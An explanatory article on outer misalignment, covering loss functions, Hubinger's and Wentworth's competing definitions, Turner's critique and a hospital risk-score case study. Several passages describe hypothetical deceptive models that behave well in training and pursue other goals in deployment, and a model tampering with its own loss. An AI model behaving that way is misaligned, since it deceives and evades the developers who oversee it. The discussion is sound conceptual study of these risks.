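# Outer misalignment as a property of loss functions and training setups

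## Loss functions, rewards and what outer misalignment means

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the objective on which developers train an AI system and what they want the system to do. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and what the trained system pursues. Developers usually build modern AI systems by writing a rule for scoring behaviour, supplying data or an environment, and running an algorithm that adjusts the system to improve its scores. The scoring rule is the training objective, and what the developers want, even if they have never put it into words, is the intended objective. If the two differ, more training on the same rule will not necessarily bring them together.

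### How a score changes a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Linear regression*, a lesson in Google's introductory course on machine learning, works through a model with only two. The model predicts a car's miles per gallon by multiplying the car's weight, in thousands of pounds, by one parameter (the slope) and adding the other (the intercept). The data cover seven cars, from the lightest, which weighs 2,370 pounds and gets 24 miles per gallon, to the heaviest, which weighs 4,420 pounds and gets 14.

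A loss function is a formula that scores a model's outputs during training, with lower scores being better. The lesson uses mean squared error, which squares the gap between each prediction and the true figure, then averages the results over the cars. The slope and intercept both start at zero, so the model predicts zero for every car and the loss is 303.71. Gradient descent then computes the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, which is −119.7 for the slope and −34.3 for the intercept. The minus signs mean that raising either parameter would lower the loss. The algorithm raises each by a hundredth of the size of its rate, to 1.2 and 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. Four more rounds bring the slope to 3.40, the intercept to 1.01 and the loss to 42.17.

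Neural networks have far more parameters, but the rule is the same. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the rule to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. With J for the loss, θ for a parameter and ε for a small step size, each round replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ. To a first approximation this changes the loss by −ε(∂J/∂θ)², which is never positive, so the loss falls as long as the step is small and ∂J/∂θ is not zero. The designers' wishes affect the outcome only through J, the examples used to compute it, and choices such as the form of the model.

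Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each case. A program acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns its behaviour a number, where higher is better. Training produces a policy, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. The learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely.

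In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A policy for this robot can be a two-row table that lists one action for each battery level.

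The textbook leaves the probabilities as symbols, but invented figures can show how the −3 reward for a rescue affects the ranking of two policies. Suppose a period of searching finds four cans on average, runs a high battery down to low half the time, and exhausts a low battery one time in ten. Searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one earns about 2.67 per step in the long run. Always searching earns about 3.42, so the reward function ranks it higher, though it strands the robot about once in twelve steps. But if each rescue is really as bad for the office as losing twenty cans, always searching is worth only about 2 per step, and the cautious policy is better. The cautious policy is better whenever a rescue is as bad as losing more than twelve cans.

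Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding anything other than the goal itself. In their chess example, a designer who rewards capturing pieces as well as winning may get a program that captures pieces but loses games. Their advice to reward only what one wants done concerns outer alignment, though they never use the word "misaligned".

Reinforcement-learning textbooks call the learner an agent and describe reward as what the agent seeks to maximize. By that definition, every such training run contains an agent, even if the policy is a two-row table. In the alignment literature, "agent" usually has a stricter meaning, a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. The can-collecting table can earn plenty of reward without representing cans, rescues or reward. Whether outer misalignment needs an agent is an interesting question only in the stricter sense.

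### What the word "misaligned" describes

The term "misalignment" is currently used loosely. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) describes it as a deviation of an AI system's behaviour or objectives from what humans intend, but later writes that reward models, preference data and written principles may themselves be misaligned with the human objective. A reward model can be faulty while the system it trains is fine, and vice versa. The car example shows four separate places where something can go wrong.

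Squared error penalizes a fuel economy prediction that is three miles per gallon too high as much as one that is three too low. For someone deciding how much fuel to carry across a desert, an overestimate could be fatal, while an underestimate would only mean carrying extra fuel. Mean squared error is therefore a training objective that does not match that purpose, and one can see the mismatch from the formula before training a model.

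The training setup consists of the training objective, the data or environment, the prompts, the architecture and the learning algorithm, so it can be bad even if the loss function is sensible. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector that developers train and evaluate on pictures of cows in grassy fields. The detector may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. The paper defines the alignment problem as the gap between what the designers want and the proxy on which the model learns, and it counts both the loss function and the data distribution as parts of the proxy. This definition does not require the model to be an agent, so it can apply to the cow detector.

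Their driving example shows why they consider the loss formula and the data together. A developer trains a self-driving network to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads slightly better than model B, but responds to rare hazards much worse. Hazards are so rare in the data that A can still have the lower average loss, although B is the safer driver. If hazards were more common in the data, the same formula could give B the lower average loss. So it is often hard to say whether a loss formula by itself matches the designers' wishes, because the answer depends on which examples the loss is averaged over.

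After the five updates above, the car model has a positive slope, so it predicts that heavier cars go further on a gallon, when in the data they go less far. The fault lies in stopping the training too early, not in squared error or the seven cars. A model can behave badly under a good objective, even after its loss has fallen by 86 per cent.

The last item is the model's goals, if it has any. The car model, which consists of two numbers, has none. In one framing from *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo describes a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how the policy values those outcomes, and misalignment as having final goals that fit human preferences poorly. Under this framing, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Someone who uses "misaligned" this way can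 accept every complaint about the desert driver's loss function and still deny that the resulting model is misaligned.

### The 2019 definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual source for the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". It begins by distinguishing a system's purpose, which is what the system is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what the system optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may not have a goal.

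The paper's plainest example of something that was optimized but does not itself optimize is a bottle cap. A person searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap runs no procedure. An image classifier is similar, according to the paper, because training has pushed it towards few errors but in general it does not itself search for ways to make fewer. The paper also uses evolution as a looser analogy, with the caveat that it probably would not survive close scrutiny. Selection for reproductive success shaped both plants and humans. Plants mostly carry out fixed responses, whereas humans make plans for their own ends, and some of those plans, such as choosing to have no children, reduce their reproductive success.

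"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. Hubinger gave a reason for this definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research. He said that a model that runs a search and a model that follows rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation.

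This condition is stricter than agency in the sense of pursuing a goal, because a system might pursue a goal without an explicit internal search. Doubts about whether a given neural network contains such a search therefore don't show that it has no goals.

The paper calls the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion this algorithm uses to choose between models, which is the loss or, in reinforcement learning, the expected total reward. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is modelled on "meta" and refers to the level below), and its internal criterion is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the learning algorithm happened to find that did well in training.

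Hubinger and colleagues use these terms to define two problems. The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

A maze example from the same paper shows the inner gap. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained system may competently go to the red objects. If the designers wanted it to reach doors, the reward function matches their goal and there is no outer gap. The can-collecting robot has the opposite problem. Its policy may earn the most reward available, but the reward function assigns the wrong value to rescues.

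Only the inner half of the definition mentions an optimizer inside the model. Without a mesa-optimizer there is no mesa-objective, so there can be no inner gap. The outer half compares a scoring rule with a human intention, and both exist before training starts. It does presuppose a base optimizer, because the base objective is defined as that optimizer's objective. But the base optimizer is the learning algorithm, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* mostly treats as a plain procedure and not as an intelligent agent.

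The paper suggests that if developers could prevent a system from carrying out any optimization of its own, it might more often be safe to train that system on an imperfect objective, since it might not push the objective to a harmful extreme. On this account, outer misalignment can exist without an optimizer in the model, but much of the reason to fear it depends on there being one.

Usage has since changed. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes inner alignment as getting the model to pursue the intended objective, whereas the 2019 paper compares the model's objective with the training objective. A model that faithfully adopts a bad reward is therefore inner-aligned by the 2019 definition but not by the survey's. Hubinger himself, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Other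 researchers have redefined an outer-aligned objective by what a model would do if it scored perfectly on it.

### Two questions

The 2019 wording allows for outer misalignment when no agent exists, and the desert driver's loss function looks like an example. But a formula has no wishes that could conflict with anyone's, so calling a loss misaligned must mean something else, perhaps that the outputs it scores best are not the ones its designers would choose. On that reading, designers can look for the fault before training. Outer misalignment would also be very common, since almost any practical loss is an approximation, and a critic could reasonably ask whether a word coined for dangerous AI should cover a poor choice of error measure.

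The question also arises for large language models, which developers first train to predict text. Hubinger argues that training on a purely predictive loss should yield a predictor rather than an agent, even in the limit. He thinks this has held through substantial scaling so far but could still break. If he is right, this stage of training involves a loss function, a very capable model and human intentions to compare them with, but no agent.

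The other question, about systems that do act, is what it means to call a reward misaligned if the trained system does not aim at its reward. Sutton and Barto write that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." If this is literally true of the trained system, then to call its reward misaligned is to predict that the system will pursue the wrong thing, which the reward function specifies. Some alignment researchers disagree, holding that reward changes a policy during training and need not be anything the policy seeks. Hubinger and colleagues already make part of this point when they observe that a system's outputs no longer depend on the base objective once training ends.

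If the forecast fails, calling the robot's reward function misaligned could still have a weaker meaning. It could mean that the function ranks constant searching above recharging, when the office would rank them the other way. It could also mean that rewards of this kind, given in this environment to this learning algorithm, tend to produce a policy the office does not want. The ranking can be worked out on paper, but the causal claim depends on facts about the whole training setup. The red-door maze shows why, since a reward function that is correct on every training example is compatible both with a system that heads for doors and with one that heads for anything red.

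## Two definitions of an outer-aligned objective

In 2020 Hubinger proposed calling an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned, which roughly means that the model aims at nothing people would object to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth defended a definition that covers the training data as well as the objective in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). The two definitions conflict over failures that appear only once a system is in use.

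### What a perfect score would mean

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes a similar definition that Hubinger had already tried. He had considered requiring the loss to equal the intended goal, up to constants, but thought this was far too high a bar. He looked at optimal models instead because a loss can guide weak models well and then fail when better training lowers it further. This failure is less likely if even the lowest-loss models are safe, though a model that falls short of the optimum can still go wrong.

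"Every model" in the 2020 definition means every possible model, including ones nobody has built, so a single harmful model that would score perfectly disqualifies an objective. Hubinger's example of a failure is training a model to maximize paperclips. More data would not help, since a perfect score requires making as many paperclips as possible.

"Perfect training" rules out faults in the learning process, such as stopping the car model after five updates, and "infinite data" rules out gaps in the examples, such as the cow detector's lack of cows on sand. Any fault that remains comes from the objective. Squared error has such a fault for the desert driver. Suppose cars of a certain weight get 18, 20 or 22 miles per gallon, equally often. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 20, however much data the developers collect. A driver who trusts it will load 20 gallons for a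 400-mile crossing, and one car in three will run out of fuel after 360 miles.

The definition of "intent aligned" depends on an agent's behavioural objective, which is what the agent appears to be optimizing. More formally, the behavioural objective is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's behaviour. The agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for that objective would take no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Because the definition considers the best possible policy, an agent with a harmless objective is intent aligned even if it makes mistakes in pursuing it.

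These definitions were circular at first. Hubinger had called an agent intent aligned if its behavioural objective was aligned with humans. A reader asked what it meant for an objective to be aligned, and noted that a weak robot with the objective of beating someone at chess would just make good moves, while a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger responded by pointing to his definition of outer alignment, which already relied on intent alignment. After the reader's next comment, he redefined intent alignment in terms of the optimal policy's actions, so the definitions now rest on human judgments about actions. The chess robot's objective counts as bad if the optimal policy for it includes drugging the tea, even if no existing robot could do so.

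### Models with no goals

Because Hubinger's definition concerns possible models, an objective can fail it even when no agent exists. But Hubinger defined intent alignment for agents, and some optimal models may have no goals. For example, a table that lists the best output for every input would score perfectly on almost any objective.

If a table cannot count as intent aligned, then almost no objective can be outer aligned, and the definition is useless. Leaving tables out of the comparison does not work either, because Hubinger's earlier version treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs. Under that version, a table and a planning agent that give the same outputs are the same model.

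One could still assign the table a behavioural objective. Inverse reinforcement learning can always find one, such as a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the table does. It can also find a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is optimal, including disastrous ones. The verdict on the table would then depend on which reward counts as its objective. One reader complained that it was far from clear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be.

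Ignoring intent and asking whether people would judge the best-scoring outputs bad seems to work. Squared error fails this test for the desert driver, although the car model has no goals. However, the test also counts harmless mistakes against an objective. Hubinger wanted to allow such mistakes because he was defending a scheme that trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, and he expected even a perfect version of the scheme to make some.

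It is unclear whether Hubinger meant the definition to cover systems without goals. When a reader asked what "trying to do what we want" could mean for predictors in general, he replied that he was not sure what the question was. Others have applied the idea to predictors regardless, and *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that many prediction tasks satisfy it.

### Memorized answers and cancer scans

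Ngo objected that a model encounters only a finite number of inputs, so one that had memorized the answers would have a perfect score. He assumed that Hubinger meant every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said this was stronger than he needed, and that it was enough for the model to give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives. Another reader pointed out that memorizing is still one way of doing that, and that if memorizers are never intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

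The memorizer is the same case as the table. If we judge a model only by its outputs, the memorizer doesn't show that a good objective is misaligned, because it gives a good answer to everything anyone ever asks it.

A harder problem is how often each input appears. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Hubinger said that infinite data includes everything from both training and deployment. In supervised learning, where each example comes with an answer, he thought the proportions would not matter, because a model with perfect loss is right every time. Wentworth replied with the example of a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. With infinite data, the same image would therefore appear sometimes with cancer and sometimes without, and no model could be right every time.

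Suppose, with invented figures, that patients with a particular image have cancer 30 per cent of the time in the training data and 60 per cent of the time in the hospital that will use the model. If the model must answer yes or no, the answer that is right more often is "no" in training and "yes" in the hospital. Now pool unlimited data from both sources. If a quarter of the pool comes from training, 52.5 per cent of these patients have cancer and the optimal answer is "yes". If 98 per cent comes from training, 30.6 per cent have cancer and the optimal answer is "no".

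Hubinger's definition needs a distribution of data as well as an objective. The training distribution alone isn't enough, because a reward function that gives 100 points for walking into lava would then count as outer aligned as long as the training environments contained no lava. Wentworth suggested judging the optimal models on the deployment distribution. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the deployment data as well as the formula. For example, squared error is dangerous to a desert driver only if cars of the same weight get different mileage.

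### Wentworth's definition

Wentworth calls a training objective and environment outer aligned if performance in training is a good proxy for performance in deployment for every possible system. A single possible system that would do well in training and badly in deployment is enough to violate this definition.

He supports this by considering a case where training produces a policy that harms people. If that policy has the highest expected reward over the training distribution, then the objective and data together ranked a harmful policy highest, which is an outer failure. If some other policy would have earned more, the learning algorithm failed to find it. So once outer alignment holds, any remaining failure must come from imperfect optimization. The argument does not depend on whether the policy contains an optimizer of its own.

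Wentworth illustrates the definition by treating evolution as a training process that selects for reproductive success. Evolution has no designers, so reproductive success in the present environment stands in for the intended objective. The table applies both definitions to his examples and to two cases from machine learning.

| Case | Wentworth's definition | Hubinger's 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|
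| A virus that evolved on an island spreads poorly on the mainland | Outer failure | Failure to generalize, neither outer nor inner |
| Humans use birth control | Outer failure | Inner failure, if humans count as optimizers |
| Humans masturbate | Inner failure | Inner failure, if humans count as optimizers |
| A deceptive model scores perfectly in training | Outer failure | Inner failure |
| Squared error strands the desert driver | Outer failure | Outer failure |

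Birth control pills did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so wanting them did not reduce reproduction there, but using them does now. Wentworth concludes that reproductive success in the ancestral environment and reproductive success in the modern one are misaligned objectives. Under Hubinger's definition, the data would include the modern environment too, and a human who was optimal across both would not use the pill to have fewer children. The objective therefore meets the definition, and the problem is in the humans evolution produced.

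Masturbation was already possible in the ancestral environment. Wentworth assumes that it wasted some reproductive effort there too, but too little for evolution to remove it quickly. A better optimizer would have found a human who did not masturbate, so the objective is not at fault under either definition. One reader doubted the biology and suggested that getting rid of old sperm might improve the health of future children. If so, masturbation may not have been a failure. A clearer case of Wentworth's inner failure is a gene variant that biases inheritance in its own favour, since it can persist while making the organism somewhat less fit.

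The virus example is most relevant to whether outer misalignment needs an agent. The virus makes no plans and pursues no goals, but under Wentworth's definition an outer failure still occurs when it reaches the mainland. Under Hubinger's definition, no outer failure occurs, because a virus that was optimal in both places would spread in both.

In this literature, a deceptive model is one that works out that it is in training, behaves well until deployment, and then acts on different goals. Hubinger holds that deception is always an inner failure, because such a model must misbehave on some input, and infinite data would include that input and lower the model's score. Wentworth counts only the training data, where the model may never have had an occasion to misbehave. It can then be among the best-scoring models, so on his definition the training objective and environment are at fault. A later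 commenter gave the extreme example of developers who add a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input, which in effect replaces the instruction "be aligned" with "be aligned during training".

Ngo objected that training can never cover everything a system will meet, so under Wentworth's definition every problem would in practice be an outer one. Wentworth answered that training and deployment can differ as long as the architecture is robust to the differences that matter, and he cited methods that learn causal structure as evidence that this is possible. But "all systems" in his definition then has to mean all systems that the architecture can represent. Without that restriction, there is always a lookup table that gives the right answers in training and terrible ones elsewhere. Hubinger similarly conceded that his own earlier version should strictly be relative to a class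 of models, and that the class he had used, all functions, was too large.

With that restriction, Wentworth's definition applies to most of the training setup, including the architecture. In a later update to his post, he accepted that Hubinger and Ngo were dividing the problem in a reasonable way, though he found their names for the parts misleading. In their terms, he claims that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. Hubinger agreed that generalization errors can occur with or without an optimizer inside the model. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether to classify those errors as "outer".

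### Measuring the gap between training and use

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose an approach similar to Wentworth's definition. They replace the single training objective with a collection of requirements, each with its own loss function, data and acceptable threshold. A self-driving car might have to keep its loss for imitating humans on ordinary roads under one threshold and its loss for collisions in hazardous situations under another, so that very good imitation could not make up for exceeding the collision threshold.

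They define a model's "mis-alignment gap" as the average squared amount by which it exceeds each threshold, taken over all the requirements, minus the same average over the requirements used in training. Suppose training covers only ordinary roads, where the model meets every threshold, but half of all the requirements concern hazards, where it exceeds each threshold by 0.4. The overall average is half of 0.16, or 0.08, and the training average is 0, so the gap is 0.08.

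If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method can estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. It needs about 3,500 fresh requirements with ten examples each, plus an equal number of draws from the training requirements. The gap is defined for one trained model, so it is unaffected by the possibility that a badly behaved table exists. The definition also does not assume that the model has goals. But someone still has to list requirements that capture what people want, a problem that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open. If the list has no requirements about pedestrians, a car that ignores them can have a gap of zero.

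### Hubinger's looser usage

Hubinger has sometimes used outer alignment to cover more than the objective. In the discussion of his earlier version, a reader asked about a model that exploits a security hole to tamper with its own loss. Hubinger called this an outer failure because he regarded the ways a loss function can be hacked as part of its specification. He added that he generally used "outer" for the objective, the loss function and the environment, and "inner" for the architecture, the optimization procedure and the inductive biases (a learning method's tendencies to favor some solutions over others).

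This is closer to Wentworth's view, since the environment supplies the training data in reinforcement learning. A maze where every door is red becomes part of the outer problem, even though the reward for reaching doors passes the 2020 definition. Hubinger, however, would call a whole training process "aligned" rather than "outer aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that he wants a training setup that developers are confident will not result in misalignment. He is describing misalignment in the model, caused by the setup.

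### Turner's complaint

In *Four usages of "loss" in AI* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people should stop calling loss functions aligned. He objects to the idea that a loss function can represent a goal. He accepts describing a loss as code running on a computer or as a mathematical function. He also accepts saying that an agent wants a low loss, if the speaker makes clear what the agent wants.

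Turner asks what we should expect if someone claims that a loss function is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. The claim might mean that a system can get a low loss on the actual computer only if it has written a good novel. It might mean that only good novels minimize the loss in some mathematical idealization of the problem. Or it might be a prediction that training on this loss, in a particular setup, will produce a model that writes good novels when prompted.

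Hubinger's definition is a version of the reading about an idealization, and it does give the announcement some content, because a possible model that scored perfectly and wrote bad novels would refute it. Turner can still ask which idealization is meant. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. The objective could be to predict the next word, to predict the next word of typical 2019 internet text, or to predict the next word of a random passage from the training data. The last of these is closest to what the developers did, but it provides no score for a prompt that was not in the data. One commenter accepts this and says there is no fact about what training signal the model received on text it never saw. In that case, "optimal on infinite data" has no meaning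 for new prompts until someone stipulates what the right next word would have been. Hubinger acknowledged a related difficulty in 2020, when he said that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept there.

Wentworth's definition avoids this difficulty because it applies the training score only to the training data and uses the designers' own standards for performance in deployment. It gives Turner a clear answer, but rarely a useful one, because some possible system will nearly always do well in training and write rubbish afterwards.

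Neither definition covers Turner's remaining reading, the prediction about what training will produce. Suppose a program learns tic-tac-toe from a reward of 1 for each win. One possible program gets a perfect score by tampering with the computer that records the wins, so the reward fails Hubinger's definition. Another plays perfectly in training and does something terrible afterwards, so the training setup fails Wentworth's definition unless the architecture rules such a program out. Yet ordinary training on this reward can produce a program that just plays tic-tac-toe. Turner would rather have developers state how they want the system to think and act, and why they expect a given loss to produce that. He argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that a loss function can produce that thinking and behavior without directly reflecting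 what developers want.

A commenter on Turner's post defended a modest use of "outer misalignment" for cases where the reward function fails to match the external behaviour the designer wants. Turner agreed that such cases occur but preferred to say that a bad action was rewarded and to specify the situations. Turner's wording is clearer and works for the desert driver's loss function, but it describes only behaviour that has come up in training.

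Another commenter, from the Alignment Research Center, thought it often helpful to ask whether a policy that behaves badly would receive a high loss. If it would, training should correct the behaviour given enough time, and the remaining risks are that training struggles to find something better or that a catastrophe happens first. If the bad behaviour would receive a low loss, there is no reason to expect more training to improve it. Designers can ask this about behaviour that no model has yet shown, provided they can recognize it as bad and work out its loss.

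## Medical prediction models trained on the wrong target or the right costs

Hospitals in the United States choose patients for extra care using risk scores, which software calculates from patients' records. Nobody considers this software an agent. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used model gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were considerably healthier. The developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost, but hospitals used it to find people who needed care.

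### Costs as a stand-in for illness

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients in greatest need, who are assumed to benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems apply prediction tools like this one to about 200 million people a year. The study did not name the product, but MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth.

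Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings from the predicted year.

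At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who checked the model only against the costs it was trained to predict would have found little wrong.

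The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including poor patients' difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the medical system. A model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still tend to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients. More cost records would not fix this, whereas the cow detector could improve with more photographs of cows on sand. The problem was the label, meaning the recorded answer with which the error formula compares each prediction. The formula itself may have been sensible. This would be an outer failure under both Hubinger's and Wentworth's definitions.

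To estimate how many places a fairer allocation would change, the researchers simulated one. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no model could have known in advance, so a better model would probably raise the share by less. The researchers did not measure how much worse off the excluded patients became, and they ruled out a large effect of the programme on the study's health measures within the same year. The study shows directly that scarce help went to healthier people, but the claim that this damaged anyone's health relies on other evidence that such programmes work.

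### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients and in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
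|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Only the label changed, so it must account for the differences. Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and captured more of the chronic conditions, but missed some of the most expensive patients.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

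The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

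Whether the original model was misaligned depends on what it was for. Its maker had some reason to predict costs, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. When the study came out, UnitedHealth said it appreciated the researchers' validation that the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company added that the score was only one of several things meant to guide enrolment, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study's claims.

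UnitedHealth's defence would have been a good one if hospitals had only wanted to find expensive patients, because the same model with the same parameters would then have matched their purpose. So a mismatch can exist only if somebody has a purpose, though that need not be the model. An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the product was a rules-based system and not artificial intelligence. Even if she was right, hospitals using its scores would still have directed help to the wrong people.

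### Better predictions of the wrong thing

Later work on this case found that improving a model's cost predictions can make it worse at finding ill patients. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

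The smaller model identified more of these patients, and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it ranks people who use a lot of care above equally ill people who use less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, for certain models, developers should leave out an input if its correlations with the label and with the real outcome, given the other inputs, have opposite signs.

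Their other example is a model that predicts arrests when the real concern is crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little influence on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to get the same record there. The person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood would therefore predict arrests better and crime worse. Extra information makes the results worse here even without a capable agent exploiting the bad objective, which is the usual worry in the alignment literature.

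These problems are hard to notice if nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that can help choose between labels using little data. In the health-cost case, it needed only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, to identify the label that minimized the bias. But it could only compare labels that somebody had already collected.

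### When a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms

The hospital case might suggest that developers should always match the training objective to their priorities as closely as possible. For a model that sorts patients into ill and healthy, those priorities include how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose doctors judge that missing a case of pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a patient has pneumonia with probability p, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating the patient and 9p from not treating. Treating is better when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1.

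Developers can build a model that follows this rule in two ways. One is to train on the ordinary log loss and treat every patient whose predicted probability is above 0.1. Log loss charges a model −log r if it gave probability r to what turned out to be true. For patients whose real probability of pneumonia is p, a prediction of r has an average loss of

−p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r),

which is lowest when r equals p. The model does best by reporting the true probability.

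The other way is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by nine. The average becomes

−9p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r),

which is lowest when r = 9p/(1 + 8p). The best prediction is now higher than the true probability. A patient with a 5 per cent chance of pneumonia gets 0.32, one with a 10 per cent chance gets exactly 0.5, and one with a 20 per cent chance gets 0.69. Treating everyone above 0.5 therefore selects the same patients as treating everyone above 0.1 with the ordinary loss.

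With the right cut-off, the weighted and ordinary losses lead to the same decisions if training is perfect, although the weighted loss looks better aligned because only it contains the doctors' priorities. If a hospital used the ordinary loss with a cut-off of 0.5, it would fail to treat patients whose risk was between 10 and 50 per cent. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, note that the two losses are equivalent with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Real training has neither, so a model learns only some of the differences between patients, and the loss affects which ones.

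### Adding the costs after training

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether putting the costs into the loss helps. Their main experiments used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. They trained a neural network to name the disease, giving one disease at a time 99 times the weight of any other class. They also trained networks to classify everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving the extra weight to the hardest class in each, cats and maple trees respectively.

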